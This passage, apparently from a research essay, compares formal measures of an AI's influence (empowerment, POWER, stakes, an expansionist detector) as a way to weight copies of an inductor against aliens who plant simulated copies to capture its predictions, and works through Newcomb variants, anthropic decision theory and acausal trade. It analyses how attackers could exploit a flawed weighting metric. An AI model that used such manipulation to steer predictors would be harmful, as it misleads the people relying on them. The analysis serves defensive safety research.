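the largest change in the probability of any combination of values. Chaotic effects largely cancel out because R compares probabilities. Suppose an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who then decides a very close election partly because of the apricots. Nobody could have predicted the winner from the breakfast, so the chances of either result are much the same with or without the AI.

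For each copy, let X be printing A and ¬X be printing B. If the list of variables includes settlements and holidays, and everything else is certain, each copy can move some combination of values from probability 0 to probability 1, so both get R = 1, although only one affects a million star systems. With twenty more variables that behave like unrelated coin tosses, both scores drop to 2^(−20), because the probability is spread over about a million combinations. Influence weighting requires a measure that ranks large effects. Armstrong and Levinstein need this less, because they want to keep R near zero.

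Counting how many variables change looks more promising, but the result depends on which variables are listed. With one variable for each star system and one for each planet's holiday, the natural copy scores 1,000,001 and the zoo copy 1. If the list also records how each of eight billion residents on each planet spends the day after the message, both copies score about eight billion, and the star systems add only about a hundredth of a percent to the natural copy's score. Restricting the list to large objects creates another problem. Naiff and Goel retell an example in which an AI's actions slightly unbalance the Earth, which shifts the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If impact were measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial in comparison. A zoo planet also has a mass and an orbit, so the zoo copy could score on such a list too.

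Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest measuring impact by how easy it is to detect. An ideal observer receives random pieces of data from some later time. The measure is the share of all the data that the observer needs before the data received is ten times as likely under one of the two possibilities, X or ¬X, as under the other. A small share means a large impact. The natural copy would eventually leave traces in a million star systems and the zoo copy on a single planet, so the shares could differ widely. But Armstrong and Levinstein concede that an unlimited observer with access to all the data might always detect the AI. An observer who could trace every collision between molecules might need very little data to detect either copy's message, and the two shares would then be about equal.

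### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as a general motive for organisms and robots, which often benefit from keeping their options open even when they have no particular task. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, compare this to owning a corkscrew when there is no bottle to open. If A_t is the agent's action and S_(t+1) is what its sensors show next, then

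empowerment = max_p(a) I(A_t; S_(t+1)).

Here I is mutual information, the average number of bits one learns about the sensor reading from knowing the action. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions at random. Empowerment is therefore the capacity of a communication channel from the agent's actions to its own sensors. It measures what the agent could do, regardless of what it does. In a deterministic world, it is log2 of the number of different sensor readings the agent can produce.

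In the test case, each copy can bring about two readings, a holiday or a working day, so each has log2 2 = 1 bit. Given more time, the natural copy might also receive news from the settlements, but the keepers could send the zoo copy false news. Influence that the agent's sensors do not detect adds nothing to the measure. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) gives the example of a robot that can push a box but has no sensor for the box's location, so it cannot perceive the effect of pushing.

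Calculating their own empowerment doesn't help the copies tell which one they are. Salge and colleagues distinguish the full state of the world from the context, the part of it the agent can recognize. To calculate empowerment in a context, the agent averages over all the states consistent with that context. Two copies with the same data are in the same context, so they get the same number. The average can even hide influence that both copies have. Suppose that A turns a lamp on and B turns it off on the natural Earth, while the keepers have wired the zoo's lamp the other way round. Each copy controls its lamp perfectly, so its actual empowerment is 1 bit. But if the average gives both planets equal weight, the lamp is equally likely to be on after A or B, and the calculated empowerment is 0 bits. The average also needs a weight for each planet, which the influence measure was supposed to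 supply.

Empowerment can be defined without the agent's own sensors. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) allows either later states of the world or later observations. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), a "sensor" is a rule that picks out the parts of the future the agent wants to control. If every particle counts, A and B lead to different states on both planets, and each copy again has 1 bit. If only star systems count, the natural copy has 1 bit and the zoo copy has none. But whoever chose that sensor had already decided that star systems matter and holidays do not. The natural copy would still have 1 bit if it could affect only one star system, because a choice between two messages carries at most 1 bit.

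An agent can have more options without being better able to reach its goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person with four possible goals and three moves, who interacts with a robot. Under one robot policy, the person can flip one of seven switches, or none, at each move. This allows 8^3 = 512 histories, or 9 bits, but the person can't reach any goal. Under the other policy, the switches do nothing, and the person can reach any one of the four goals at any of the three moves, or none. This allows only 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits. If influence is measured in these bits, keepers could give a zoo planet more influence than a natural Earth by installing switches.

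Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also study goal revelation, the information an outcome gives about which goal the person was pursuing. In their example with two goals, the person reaches the intended goal 90% of the time. If someone swaps the results, so that pursuing one goal brings about the other, the person never succeeds, but goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits.

### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They wanted to prove that in many environments, most goals make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open. A goal here is a reward function R, which assigns a number to each state of the world. Let V*_R(s, γ) be the highest total reward that the agent can expect from state s onwards, if each step counts γ times as much as the one before it. For a probability distribution D over reward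 functions,

POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E_(R∼D)[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)].

Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer change. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step.

In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, the reward for each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a final state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. If the agent can stay in its present state or alternate between it and a second state where it cannot remain, its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 for γ = 0.9.

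In the test case, when γ is close to 1, a single day hardly matters. The natural copy can choose between two lasting futures, which gives it a POWER of about 2/3. The zoo copy has only one lasting future and a POWER of about 1/2. The natural copy correctly scores higher, but in a world with just these two copies, it would get only 57% of the weight. More options would not help much, because the largest of n random numbers averages n/(n + 1), which is always below 1, and a copy with no options still has 1/2. Under this distribution, no copy can therefore have more than twice the POWER of another, and a billion zoo copies would outweigh one natural copy. Subtracting 1/2 from every score would give a copy without options a weight of zero, but a copy with two lasting options would still get a third as much weight as one with unlimited options.

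The scores also depend on the distribution of reward functions. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only possible reward function rewards only the final state, an agent stuck there has the highest POWER. Similarly, if only the rebuilt zoo planet had value, the zoo copy would have a POWER of 1 and the natural copy 0. Turner and colleagues answer that some comparisons hold for most distributions, in particular when one state has a counterpart to every option in the other, plus additional options. A natural Earth would normally meet that condition when compared with a zoo. This makes the ranking of the two copies more reliable, but not the ratio of their scores. Adding 1 to every reward changes the ratio from 2/3 : 1/2 to 5/3 : 3/2, although the agent would make the same choices.

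Naiff and Goel describe a related measure for single actions, based on attainable utility. It uses a fixed set of reward functions. If Q_i(s, a) is the most that the agent could achieve under function i after taking action a, and ∅ stands for doing nothing, the impact of a is

Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅).

Dividing by the baseline removes the scale. An act that halves what a copy could achieve scores 0.5 for both the natural copy and the zoo copy, even if the natural copy could originally achieve a billion times as much.

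### An expansionist as a detector

Another proposal from work on controlling AI measures an agent's influence by the difference it would make to a hypothetical rival expansionist, a machine that spreads through space and fills it with some product, such as staples. If the agent is in its path, the expansionist will either detect the agent, be hampered by it, or carry on undisturbed because the agent is deeply hidden. If the expansionist would gain almost nothing from knowing whether the agent exists, the agent has very little influence.

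Let X be the event that switches on the agent, Y the event that switches on the expansionist, and e the evidence from before either event. Each utility function v from some large set describes something that the expansionist might want. The importance of the agent can then be written as

max_v |E(v | X, Y, e) − E(v | ¬X, Y, e)|.

The set must exclude functions that assign value to the agent for its own sake. A machine that wanted staples if X had happened, and paperclips otherwise, would find X extremely important for no good reason. In the original proposal, the agent should be far less important than the expansionist. Another version compares the agent with an ordinary human, whose importance one can estimate from the effects of their death.

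For the two copies, let X again be printing A and ¬X printing B. Let v be the number of star systems that the expansionist fills, and suppose that it cannot take a settled one. If the natural copy prints A, v is a million lower than if it prints B. The zoo copy's choice of message doesn't change v, because the keepers control the space around the planet. The scores are a million and zero, so the measure clearly separates the copies.

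But the scores depend on where and when the expansionist starts. With a large enough head start, it takes the million systems whether or not people have settled them, and the natural copy scores zero too. Under the proposal, the expansionist therefore starts with a standard set of resources. Resources are hard to define in general, but some useful ones are fairly easy to list.

The more serious weakness is that other agents matter to an expansionist only as competitors. In the sealed-room story, a prediction can decide whether the humans or the aliens control a powerful system. If either side would defend the same region of space, the expansionist loses the same number of star systems either way. The natural copy then scores zero on the decision that influence weighting was supposed to protect.

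### Stakes

The stakes of a copy are the difference in value between the best and worst outcomes that its choice can bring about. For copy i and a utility function U,

stakes_i = max_a E[U | do(A_i = a)] − min_a E[U | do(A_i = a)].

If each settled star system is worth 1 and each holiday 0.001, the natural copy has stakes of 1,000,000.001 and the zoo copy has stakes of 0.001, a ratio of about a billion to one. Adding a constant to all values or multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change this ratio. This invariance is an advantage over POWER, because neither change affects which choice is best.

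But the result can depend on which utility function the definition uses. For a person who cares only about holidays, both copies have stakes of 0.001 and get equal weight.

Carey and colleagues' causal models can isolate one route by which a decision affects utility. In their notation, U_(X_d) is the utility that would result if variable X had the value it takes under decision d, while the decision kept its actual value. An agent has a control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, some alternative d changes expected utility through X in a situation that could arise. In the test case, the natural copy has a control incentive on settlements, and both copies have one on holidays. But a control incentive is either present or absent, regardless of how much is at stake.

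To avoid committing to a single utility function, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest taking a large set of functions, meant to cover everything people might care about, and using the largest change in expected value under any of them. For copies, however, the functions would need a common scale. If each ranges from 0 to 1, a function that depends only on the zoo's holiday gives the zoo copy a score of 1, and the natural copy cannot score higher.

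Stakes are the closest of these definitions to what people have already proposed for copies. The commenter who argued that a copy should behave as if it were on Earth, because its impact there is far larger, was informally comparing stakes. Attackers on the universal prior may use a similar weighting. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* quotes a passage by Christiano in which they weight their targets by "something like their importance to us". Like the commenter's comparison, this weighting depends on someone's values and has no formula.

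### The definitions side by side

In the test case, the definitions give the following results.

| Definition | Natural copy | Zoo copy | What someone must choose first | Original purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (largest change in probability) | 1 | 1 | The variables that describe a world | Limiting an AI's side effects |
| Empowerment (own sensors) | 1 bit | 1 bit | The sensors and the time span | Motivating organisms and robots |
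| POWER (random rewards, γ near 1) | About 2/3 | About 1/2 | The distribution of reward functions | Studying when agents seek power |
| Expansionist test | 1,000,000 | 0 | The expansionist's goals and starting resources | Controlling an AI's influence |
| Stakes | About 1,000,000 | 0.001 | The utility function | Comparing choices, including those of copies |

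## Simulated agents with real influence, and copies whose choices are linked

Influence weighting favours natural copies only if simulated copies have little effect on the world. Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in print in 1969, has a version in which the simulated copy has a greater effect than the natural one. In the standard problem, an agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box, or both. A predictor has already forecast her choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted she would take that box alone. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because her choice cannot change their contents. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, because doing so is good evidence that it contains the million.

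Now suppose the predictor makes the forecast by simulating the agent in detail. The simulated copy has the same experiences as the real one, so the agent cannot tell which she is. The simulated copy's choice decides whether the million goes into the box, while the real copy's choice decides only whether the agent also gets the $1,000. If both copies care about the real agent's money, the simulated copy's stakes are $1,000,000 and the real copy's are $1,000. Influence weighting then gives the simulated copy 1,000,000 / 1,001,000 of the weight, or about 99.9%.

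The simulated copy matters this much because someone outside the simulation acts on its output. Attackers could arrange the same thing. If they settle a thousand star systems whenever a simulated copy prints message A, and otherwise leave them empty, that copy's stakes include those thousand star systems. This works only if the attackers actually base their decision on the output.

### Averaging over the two roles

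In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that only a simulation of this kind could predict people almost perfectly. The technology for it is far beyond current capabilities and may be impossible. He also assumes that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person would be conscious, because otherwise the agent could conclude from her own consciousness that she is not simulated.

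In his analysis, the agent gives each role a probability of one half. Taking one box instead of two loses $1,000 if she is real and gains $1,000,000 if she is simulated, whatever the other copy does. Under causal decision theory, the expected gain is

½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500.

Under evidential decision theory, it is $999,000 × R, where R is the probability that the two copies choose alike. When R is close to one, this is about twice the causal figure, which includes only the $499,500 that one copy contributes on average. The evidential calculation also includes what the other copy probably contributes.

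Neal also solves the problem by averaging the payoffs of the two roles. If the other copy takes one box, the average payoff is $1,000,000 for taking one box and $500,500 for taking both. If the other copy takes both, the averages are $500,500 and $1,000, respectively. Taking one box is better by $499,500 in either case, so even causal decision theory recommends it.

This method gives the roles equal weight and accounts for the difference in stakes only through the payoffs. Taking one box is worthwhile if the probability of being simulated exceeds 1 in 1,001. If the agent also applied influence weights, that threshold would wrongly fall to about 1 in a million.

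The result also depends on what the simulated copy wants. If she did not care about the real agent's money, her stakes would be zero and the real copy would get all the weight. Causal decision theory would then again recommend taking both boxes. Neal considers such indifference unrealistic, because the simulated copy has nearly the same thoughts as the real agent and is never sure that she isn't the real agent.

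### Simulations inside simulations

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that simulated AI agents in a prisoner's dilemma can have influence without a predictor. Suppose two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Before they choose, a device shows them a simulation of themselves playing the game.

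A single simulation doesn't help. Agents that see it know that they are real and that their choices can no longer affect each other, so both defect. Kovarik and colleagues therefore let the simulated agents watch a simulation as well, and so on downwards. Their model makes three assumptions:

- At each level, the device runs a further simulation with probability p, and the agents see everything that happened in it before they choose. With probability 1 − p, they have to choose at once.
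- The agents cannot distinguish a simulated situation from the real one.
- Only the choices at the top level have direct consequences in the real world. Simulated choices matter only as information for the agents above.

They prove that this game is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game in which each round counts p times as much as the one before, so any pair of strategies has the same expected payoffs in both. The deepest simulation, which finishes first, corresponds to the first round. The folk theorem for repeated games therefore applies. If p is close enough to one, any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium, provided that each agent gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Mutual cooperation is such an outcome, but so are some very unfair ones, and mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

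An agent can see how many simulations ran below it, but not how many levels are above it. Under most rules for self-locating belief, the probability of n levels above is pⁿ(1 − p). If p is 0.99, an agent has a 1% chance of being real. Suppose both agents cooperate until they see a defection on the screen and defect from then on. A real agent gains 2 by defecting. If a simulated agent defects, the agents above it see this and defect too, which lowers the real payoff from 3 to 1. The expected change from defecting is 0.01 × 2 − 0.99 × 2 = −1.96, so cooperating is better.

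Strictly, the agents at different levels are not copies in the sense used here, because each has seen a different number of simulations. But the real agent and the simulated agent at any level can each change the payoff by 2, so weighting by stakes gives the same result as counting. If both agents always defected, whatever the screen showed, no simulated choice would change the payoff, and only the real agent would have stakes. The simulated agents' influence therefore depends on the policies of the agents who watch them.

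### Three copies and one vote

Linked copies always make the same choice because they run the same procedure on the same input. Suppose three linked copies vote on whether to rescue 300 people from a ship, the majority decides, and all three vote yes. If only one vote were changed, the rescue would still go ahead by two votes to one, so no single vote makes a difference. If all three were changed, the 300 people would not be rescued. If this effect is split equally, each copy is credited with rescuing 100 people.

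Each method gives a different total. Changing one vote at a time gives every copy an influence of zero, although together the copies decide the outcome. Crediting every copy with the whole effect gives a total of 900 people for a ship that carries 300. Splitting the effect equally gives a total of 300, but the split is a rule for sharing credit and does not correspond to any change one copy could make.

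The choice of method changes the weights. Suppose a fourth copy, alone on another planet, decides whether to rescue another 300 people. If each copy gets credit only for effects on its own planet, the fourth copy has all the weight under the first method, 25% under the second and 50% under the third. If the other three copies are about to see something else, an influence-weighted inductor would give the fourth copy's next observation a probability equal to that copy's weight.

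Neal studies a similar vote in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor runs three simulated copies of the agent and forecasts the choice that most of them make. Each of the four copies, including the non-simulated one, may choose at random, taking one box with probability p. All four use the same p, but their choices can differ. A simulated copy changes the forecast only if the other two simulations split, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p), so its expected stakes are 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000.

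| Probability of taking one box | Stakes of each simulated copy | Stakes of the real copy | Combined weight of the three simulated copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $1,000 | 0% |
| 0.99983 | About $333 | $1,000 | 50% |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $1,000 | 99.9% |

The middle row is Neal's optimum. A copy has a one in four chance of being real, so taking one box changes the expected payoff by

−¼ × $1,000 + ¾ × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000.

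This is zero at p = 0.99983, where the agent can expect eight cents more than the million she would get by always taking one box. Neal takes this small gain to refute the idea that the real and simulated participants are one person who must make a single choice. The difference between the first two rows is a bigger problem for an influence measure, because a change of less than 0.02 percentage points in the copies' shared policy moves half the weight from the real copy to the simulated ones.

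### Linkings and responsibility

Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory* (2011, revised 2017) avoids dividing the credit. It relies on linkings, which are restrictions on the combinations of decisions that two agents could reach, such as "we will both choose the same". A linking is self-confirming if the agents' belief in it leads them to decisions that make it true. Two identical copies choose alike whether they believe they will choose the same or differently, so only the first belief is self-confirming.

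An agent that follows the theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same. It then maximizes expected utility given the linking, using the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds. In the rescue vote, it compares three yes votes with three no votes. The difference is 300 people, and no copy has to know its share to work this out.

Armstrong applies the theory to Sleeping Beauty, a standard problem about self-locating belief. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice and erase her memory in between. Each time she wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she cares about the total amount of money and pays x each time, her expected gain is

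½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2,

so she should buy at any price below £2/3. If she cares about the average gain per waking, the two purchases after tails count as one and the limit is £1/2.

The usual approach starts with the probability of tails. The self-sampling assumption keeps it at 1/2, because the number of copies in a world does not affect that world's probability. The self-indication assumption raises it to 2/3, because two of the three possible wakings follow tails. *Anthropics* (Armstrong, 2016) argues that the debate overemphasizes these probabilities and neglects whether copies see their decisions as linked. In its terms, a copy with total responsibility counts the whole result of a joint decision as its own, while a copy with individual responsibility counts only its share. For a Beauty who counts money, the highest acceptable prices are as follows.

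| Probability of tails | Individual responsibility | Total responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (self-sampling) | £1/2 | £2/3 |
| 2/3 (self-indication) | £2/3 | £4/5 |

Two of the four combinations give £2/3. The second waking doubles the amount at stake under self-sampling with total responsibility, and doubles the weight of tails relative to heads under self-indication with individual responsibility. An observer who knows only that Beauty stops buying at 67 pence cannot tell which of these two combinations she uses. For the same reason, as Armstrong points out, an evidential decision theorist who uses self-sampling generally makes the same decisions as a causal decision theorist who uses self-indication. The price of £4/5 comes from counting the second waking twice, once in the probability and once in the stakes. A Beauty who pays more than £2/3 loses money on average.

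Dividing responsibility among copies also requires counting them correctly. Suppose that after tails, Beauty wakes once in a red room and once in a blue room, and the colour doesn't affect her decision. She can tell the two wakings apart, so a rule that counts only indistinguishable copies would not divide the responsibility between them. But her choices are still linked, and anthropic decision theory uses that link directly, so it gives the same answer whatever the colours are.

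Linkings can also hold for some decisions and not others. In one of Armstrong's examples, each of two agents has an independent 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour enough to value it at five pence more. They can safely assume that they will agree if the price is below £2/3 or more than five pence above it. If they assumed this for prices in between, an agent that liked the colour would buy and one that didn't would refuse, so they could disagree.

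A causal decision theorist may object that treating decisions as linked assumes evidential reasoning. Armstrong replies that even causal decision theorists would want other agents, including their own future copies, to reason this way. The theory is less complete for agents that are not identical, since they may disagree about how to divide the gains from cooperating. Armstrong leaves open how to settle such disagreements and how to treat decisions that are probably, but not certainly, linked.

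### One simulation among a million clones

A predictor only has to simulate an agent once to forecast the choices of any number of exact clones. Suppose a million clones each face their own pair of boxes, and the predictor fills every opaque box according to a single simulation. An agent who gives all copies equal weight has a chance of about one in a million of being the simulation. But the simulated copy decides whether a million boxes each receive $1,000,000. If the agent cares about the clones' total winnings, taking one box has an expected gain of

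($10¹² − 1,000,000 × $1,000) / 1,000,001 ≈ $999,000.

The low probability and the high stakes balance out. Each additional clone adds $1,000 to the stakes of the real copies and $1,000,000 to the simulation's, so a stakes measure gives the simulation about 99.9% of the weight, as it did with only one real agent.

The calculation works only if the agent has the same goal in every role. Suppose each clone cares only about its own money, and the simulated copy cares about just one clone's winnings. The chance of being the simulation then adds about $1 to the expected gain from taking one box, and the chance of being real subtracts about $1,000. So the agent takes both boxes, and every clone gets only $1,000.

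Taylor's post *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* proves a general version of this balance. UDT is updateless decision theory, CDT is causal decision theory, and SIA is the self-indication assumption. In problems where an agent without memory acts on its current observation, an agent using CDT and SIA could always follow the best overall policy without wanting to deviate.

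The converse is false, because such an agent considers only one deviation at a time. In Neal's problem with three simulations, suppose every copy expects the others to take both boxes. A copy that took only one box could not change the majority, and it would lose $1,000 if it were real. So all four take both boxes and forgo the million.

### Weights for anything that depends on the agent

A predictor may forecast a choice without running anything that resembles the agent. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, extend the approach to such cases. They use the term "dependant" for anything whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy. They give each dependant a weight ρ, which measures how strongly it responds to a slight change in that policy. The agent's probability of being a given dependant is proportional to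 ρ multiplied by the number of times that dependant is expected to act.

ρ describes the agent's effect on a dependant, not the dependant's effect on the world, so this is not a measure of influence on the world, though it resembles one. Cooper and colleagues also require that these probabilities not depend on the agent's utility function, which rules out weighting by stakes. They prove that the policy an agent would have chosen in advance is compatible with causal decision theory under these probabilities whenever the dependants respond smoothly to changes in the policy. As in Taylor's theorem, worse policies can be compatible too. In one of their examples, a variant of the prisoner's dilemma between twins, cooperating with a probability of about 0.88 is best and about 0.36 is worst, and both policies are compatible with causal decision theory.

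The weights are not unique either. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box with a probability of 75% if the agent takes one box and 25% if she takes both. With ρ = 1, the agent has a one in two chance of being the predictor's forecast, in which case taking one box raises the probability of the million by 50 percentage points. With ρ = 2, she has a two in three chance of being the forecast, but taking one box then raises that probability by only 25 percentage points. Both choices of ρ are valid, and they lead to the same decision because the expected gain from the million is 500 times the expected loss of the $1,000 in each case. Cooper and colleagues point out that there are infinitely many valid choices.

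The same ambiguity arises with actual simulations. A predictor who bases the forecast on three simulations could run a fourth and ignore it. This would make the agent more likely to be simulated but reduce the average effect of a simulated choice. The decision depends only on the product of this probability and this effect, so neither factor can be inferred from the decision alone.

### Which decision theory can use which number

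Causal decision theory can use the difference that one copy's choice makes while the other choices stay fixed. In Newcomb's problem with one simulation, this gives each copy a definite number. Let s be 1 if the simulated copy takes one box and 0 otherwise, and let r be 1 if the real copy takes both boxes and 0 otherwise. The payoff in dollars is

1,000,000·s + 1,000·r.

Changing s changes the payoff by $1,000,000 whatever r is, because the payoff is a sum of separate terms, one for each copy. With a million clones there are more terms, but each still depends on a single choice.

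The three-copy vote has no such sum. If a, b and c are 1 for yes and 0 for no, the result is

ab + bc + ca − 2abc,

and changing a from 0 to 1 changes it by b + c − 2bc. This is 1 if the other two votes differ and 0 if they agree. A causal measure therefore has no fixed number for one voter until someone specifies how the others vote, and for linked copies, which always agree, that number is zero.

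Evidential decision theory counts everything a choice is evidence for. With an almost perfect predictor, taking one box instead of two is worth about $999,000 to each copy, real or simulated, because each can expect the other to make the same choice. An influence measure based on these numbers would give both copies equal weight. In the vote, it would credit every voter with all 300 people. Anthropic decision theory and updateless evaluation likewise assign a value to the joint choice or the whole policy, and neither has to divide that value among copies.

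In Taylor's original story, inductors that have received the same data all give the same prediction, so they are linked. Each can still have its own influence if each planet's future depends only on the prediction made there, because the total effect is then a sum with one term per planet. The effect can't be divided this way if people on one planet act on the combined output of inductors on several other planets, for example by taking a majority vote.

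## Why the measure must already know which parts of the world matter

If each planet's future depends only on the copy there, the copies' effects can be added up, but someone still has to decide what each effect is worth. In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Taylor objects to her own suggestion because some regions of space are more habitable for humans than others. An inductor whose output decides the future of a habitable region should get more weight than one whose output decides the future of an equally large uninhabitable region. A good metric therefore has to rank the regions of the universe before the inductor makes any predictions.

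But people find out which regions are habitable by induction, from telescope data, biology and the record of how humans have lived so far. An influence-weighted inductor can't learn this the same way, because it needs the weights for its first prediction and the weights depend on how the regions are ranked. If it starts with equal weights instead, the planted copies outnumber the natural ones, so what the aliens show the planted copies determines what the inductor learns about the value of different regions. The formal definitions of influence don't solve this problem, because someone has to choose their inputs in advance. Stakes require a utility function, and POWER requires a distribution of reward functions. Taylor calls getting the metric right before being able to do induction "a pretty hard problem". She was pessimistic about solving it, and reports that Christiano was too when they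 talked.

### Paying in worthless space

Aliens can exploit a wrong metric by giving zoo Earths access to a region that the metric overrates. Taylor gives no figures for this, so the following ones are invented for illustration. Suppose the metric counts volume. The natural copy's decision determines the future of one unit of valuable space, full of stars and planets. The keepers of a single zoo Earth let its people decide what happens to 1,000 units of nearly empty space between galaxies. Nobody wants this space, so the offer costs the aliens nothing. The natural copy's weight is

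1 / (1 + 1,000) ≈ 0.1%,

and the inductor gives the aliens' message a probability of 99.9%.

With equal weights, the aliens needed a thousand planted copies to reach that figure, and a single zoo copy would have given them only 50%. A bad metric can therefore leave the humans worse off than counting every copy equally.

Keeping the metric secret wouldn't help much. A zoo copy runs the same procedure as the humans' inductor, and the metric is part of that procedure, so anyone who can build the copy can look up which worthless things score highly. A metric that contained a long random key might stop the aliens from building copies at all, but the protection would then come from the key, which the humans could have added to x instead.

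If the metric is correct and scores empty space at zero, the thousand units give the aliens no weight. To reach half the weight, they have to let the people on the zoo Earth control one unit of valuable space, as much as the natural copy controls. To reach nine tenths, they have to give up nine units. In general, to reach a share s of the weight, they have to give up s/(1 − s) units.

### When capture becomes an exchange

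At that price, capturing the prediction may not be worthwhile. Assume that the aliens value space as humans do, that the inductor picks its message at random according to its forecast, and that the aliens take over the natural copy's unit if it picks theirs. They pay s/(1 − s) and gain s on average, so their net gain is

s − s/(1 − s) = −s²/(1 − s),

which is negative for any positive s. For half the weight, they give up a whole unit in return for an even chance of winning one. The people on the two planets together can then expect to control 1.5 units instead of 1. Someone who cares only about the natural Earth would still see this as a loss, because it has an even chance of losing everything.

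A comment under the forum writer David Matolcsi's post, *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, reaches a similar conclusion without a formula. If people judge their decisions by the overall result across all worlds, would-be manipulators use up more influence than they gain, and would probably do better to trade. Matolcsi distinguishes between tricks and deals. If simulators recreate him in a tiny simulation, he doesn't care what happens there. If they recreate him in a big one, or promise him things in the outside world, he considers this "a fair deal" that should influence his decisions. He would like to make such deals, provided that humans get a fair share of the value and don't give up everything for a single favourable observation. Providing that observation would take the simulators as few resources as providing empty space does in the example above.

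The exchange is real only if the people in the zoo also get what the aliens offer, and a correct ranking of regions doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the keepers will give them one unit of valuable space if they follow the message and nothing if they ignore it. The stakes of their choice are one unit, and they stay the same if the keepers reverse the terms and give the unit only to people who ignore the message. If the people then follow it, the keepers get the weight and give nothing in return. Taylor's post does not discuss this case. One possible fix is to measure how much better off a copy's people are if they act on a correct prediction instead of an incorrect one. Under the reversed terms, acting on the correct prediction harms them, so the zoo copy would get no weight.

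### Trading with parties one can never meet

Taylor compares the problem to acausal trade, which is bargaining between parties who cannot interact. Suppose two civilizations are so far apart that no signal can ever pass between them. One has wet planets and wants more deserts in the universe, while the other has dry planets and wants more forests. If each concludes, by reasoning about the other, that the other will set aside some planets only if it does the same, both may do so, and both get more of what they want.

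Taylor argues that such a trade can be a bad idea for anyone who does not already know which parts of space, and which other resources, they value. A buyer in an ordinary trade can inspect the goods, return them or stop buying, but in acausal trade nothing arrives. The desert-loving civilization gets only the existence of distant deserts, so its own valuation is the only check on whether the trade was worth making. If it mistakenly counts every sandy surface as a desert, its partner can meet the terms by scattering sand over a few useless moons. The desert lovers will have given up good planets and will never find out that they got no real deserts in return.

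A metric similarly sets how much of each resource aliens must provide for a given share of the prediction. But traders can decline an offer or wait until they understand their own values better. An influence-weighted inductor accepts every offer automatically, because its formula converts whatever the zoo copies control into weight.

Matolcsi thinks that a non-negligible part of our influence comes from large simulations whose results the simulators take seriously for reasons of acausal trade. He thinks this should change little for now, because the most important thing in those simulations is also to avoid being killed or disempowered, and to show that our civilization is worth trading with. He expects such considerations to become central to how people shape the world once the dangerous period is over. Until then, he recommends some extra care not to destroy other species and cultures irreversibly.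 People can follow this policy while their values are unsettled, but the inductor needs its weights straight away.

### How accurate the metric has to be

Taylor does not estimate how large an error the weighting could tolerate. The calculations in this part go beyond her argument, and all their figures are illustrative.

Some errors, such as doubling every score, do no harm because they leave the weights unchanged. Uneven errors may also be tolerable when the natural copies have a large lead. Suppose every score is within a factor f of the true value. In the worst case, the natural copies' scores are too low by a factor of f and the planted copies' scores are too high by the same factor, so the odds in favour of natural copies fall by a factor of f². Tomasik's estimate, which did not allow for deliberate attackers, gave odds of ten million to one in favour of natural copies. Errors of a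 factor of 1,000 would still leave odds of ten to one, and the natural copies would lose their majority only if f exceeded about 3,000.

No such limit applies to worthless space, because any positive score overstates its value by an infinite factor. If a unit of empty space scores 0.001, the thousand units in the earlier example have as much weight as the natural copy. A score of 0.00001 reduces their share to about 1%, but the aliens can offset this by offering a hundred times as much empty space.

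Giving every doubtful region a score of zero risks underrating regions that matter. A surveyor who ranked the world's land by value in 1850 would have put the Arabian desert near the bottom, because he didn't know about the oil. If the metric underrates the natural copy's region by a factor of 100, the aliens can match its score with a hundredth of the region's real value.

Attackers also choose which errors to use. Suppose there are a hundred kinds of region, all equally valuable, and the natural copy controls one unit of each. The metric scores ninety-nine kinds correctly, at 1 per unit, and the remaining kind at 50. The natural copy's total is then 149 instead of 100, which looks like a moderate error. But the aliens can choose to offer only the overrated kind, and they need 149/50, or about three units of it, to get half the weight. With a correct metric they would need a hundred units,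 so an error in 1% of the kinds reduces the amount they need by a factor of about 34.

What matters for security is therefore the best bargain that the metric offers. Let r be the amount of score that the zoo copies receive for each unit of value the aliens give up, where the natural copy's region has a score of 1 and is worth 1 to the aliens. A share s of the weight now costs s/(r(1 − s)), and the aliens' expected net gain is

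s − s/(r(1 − s)).

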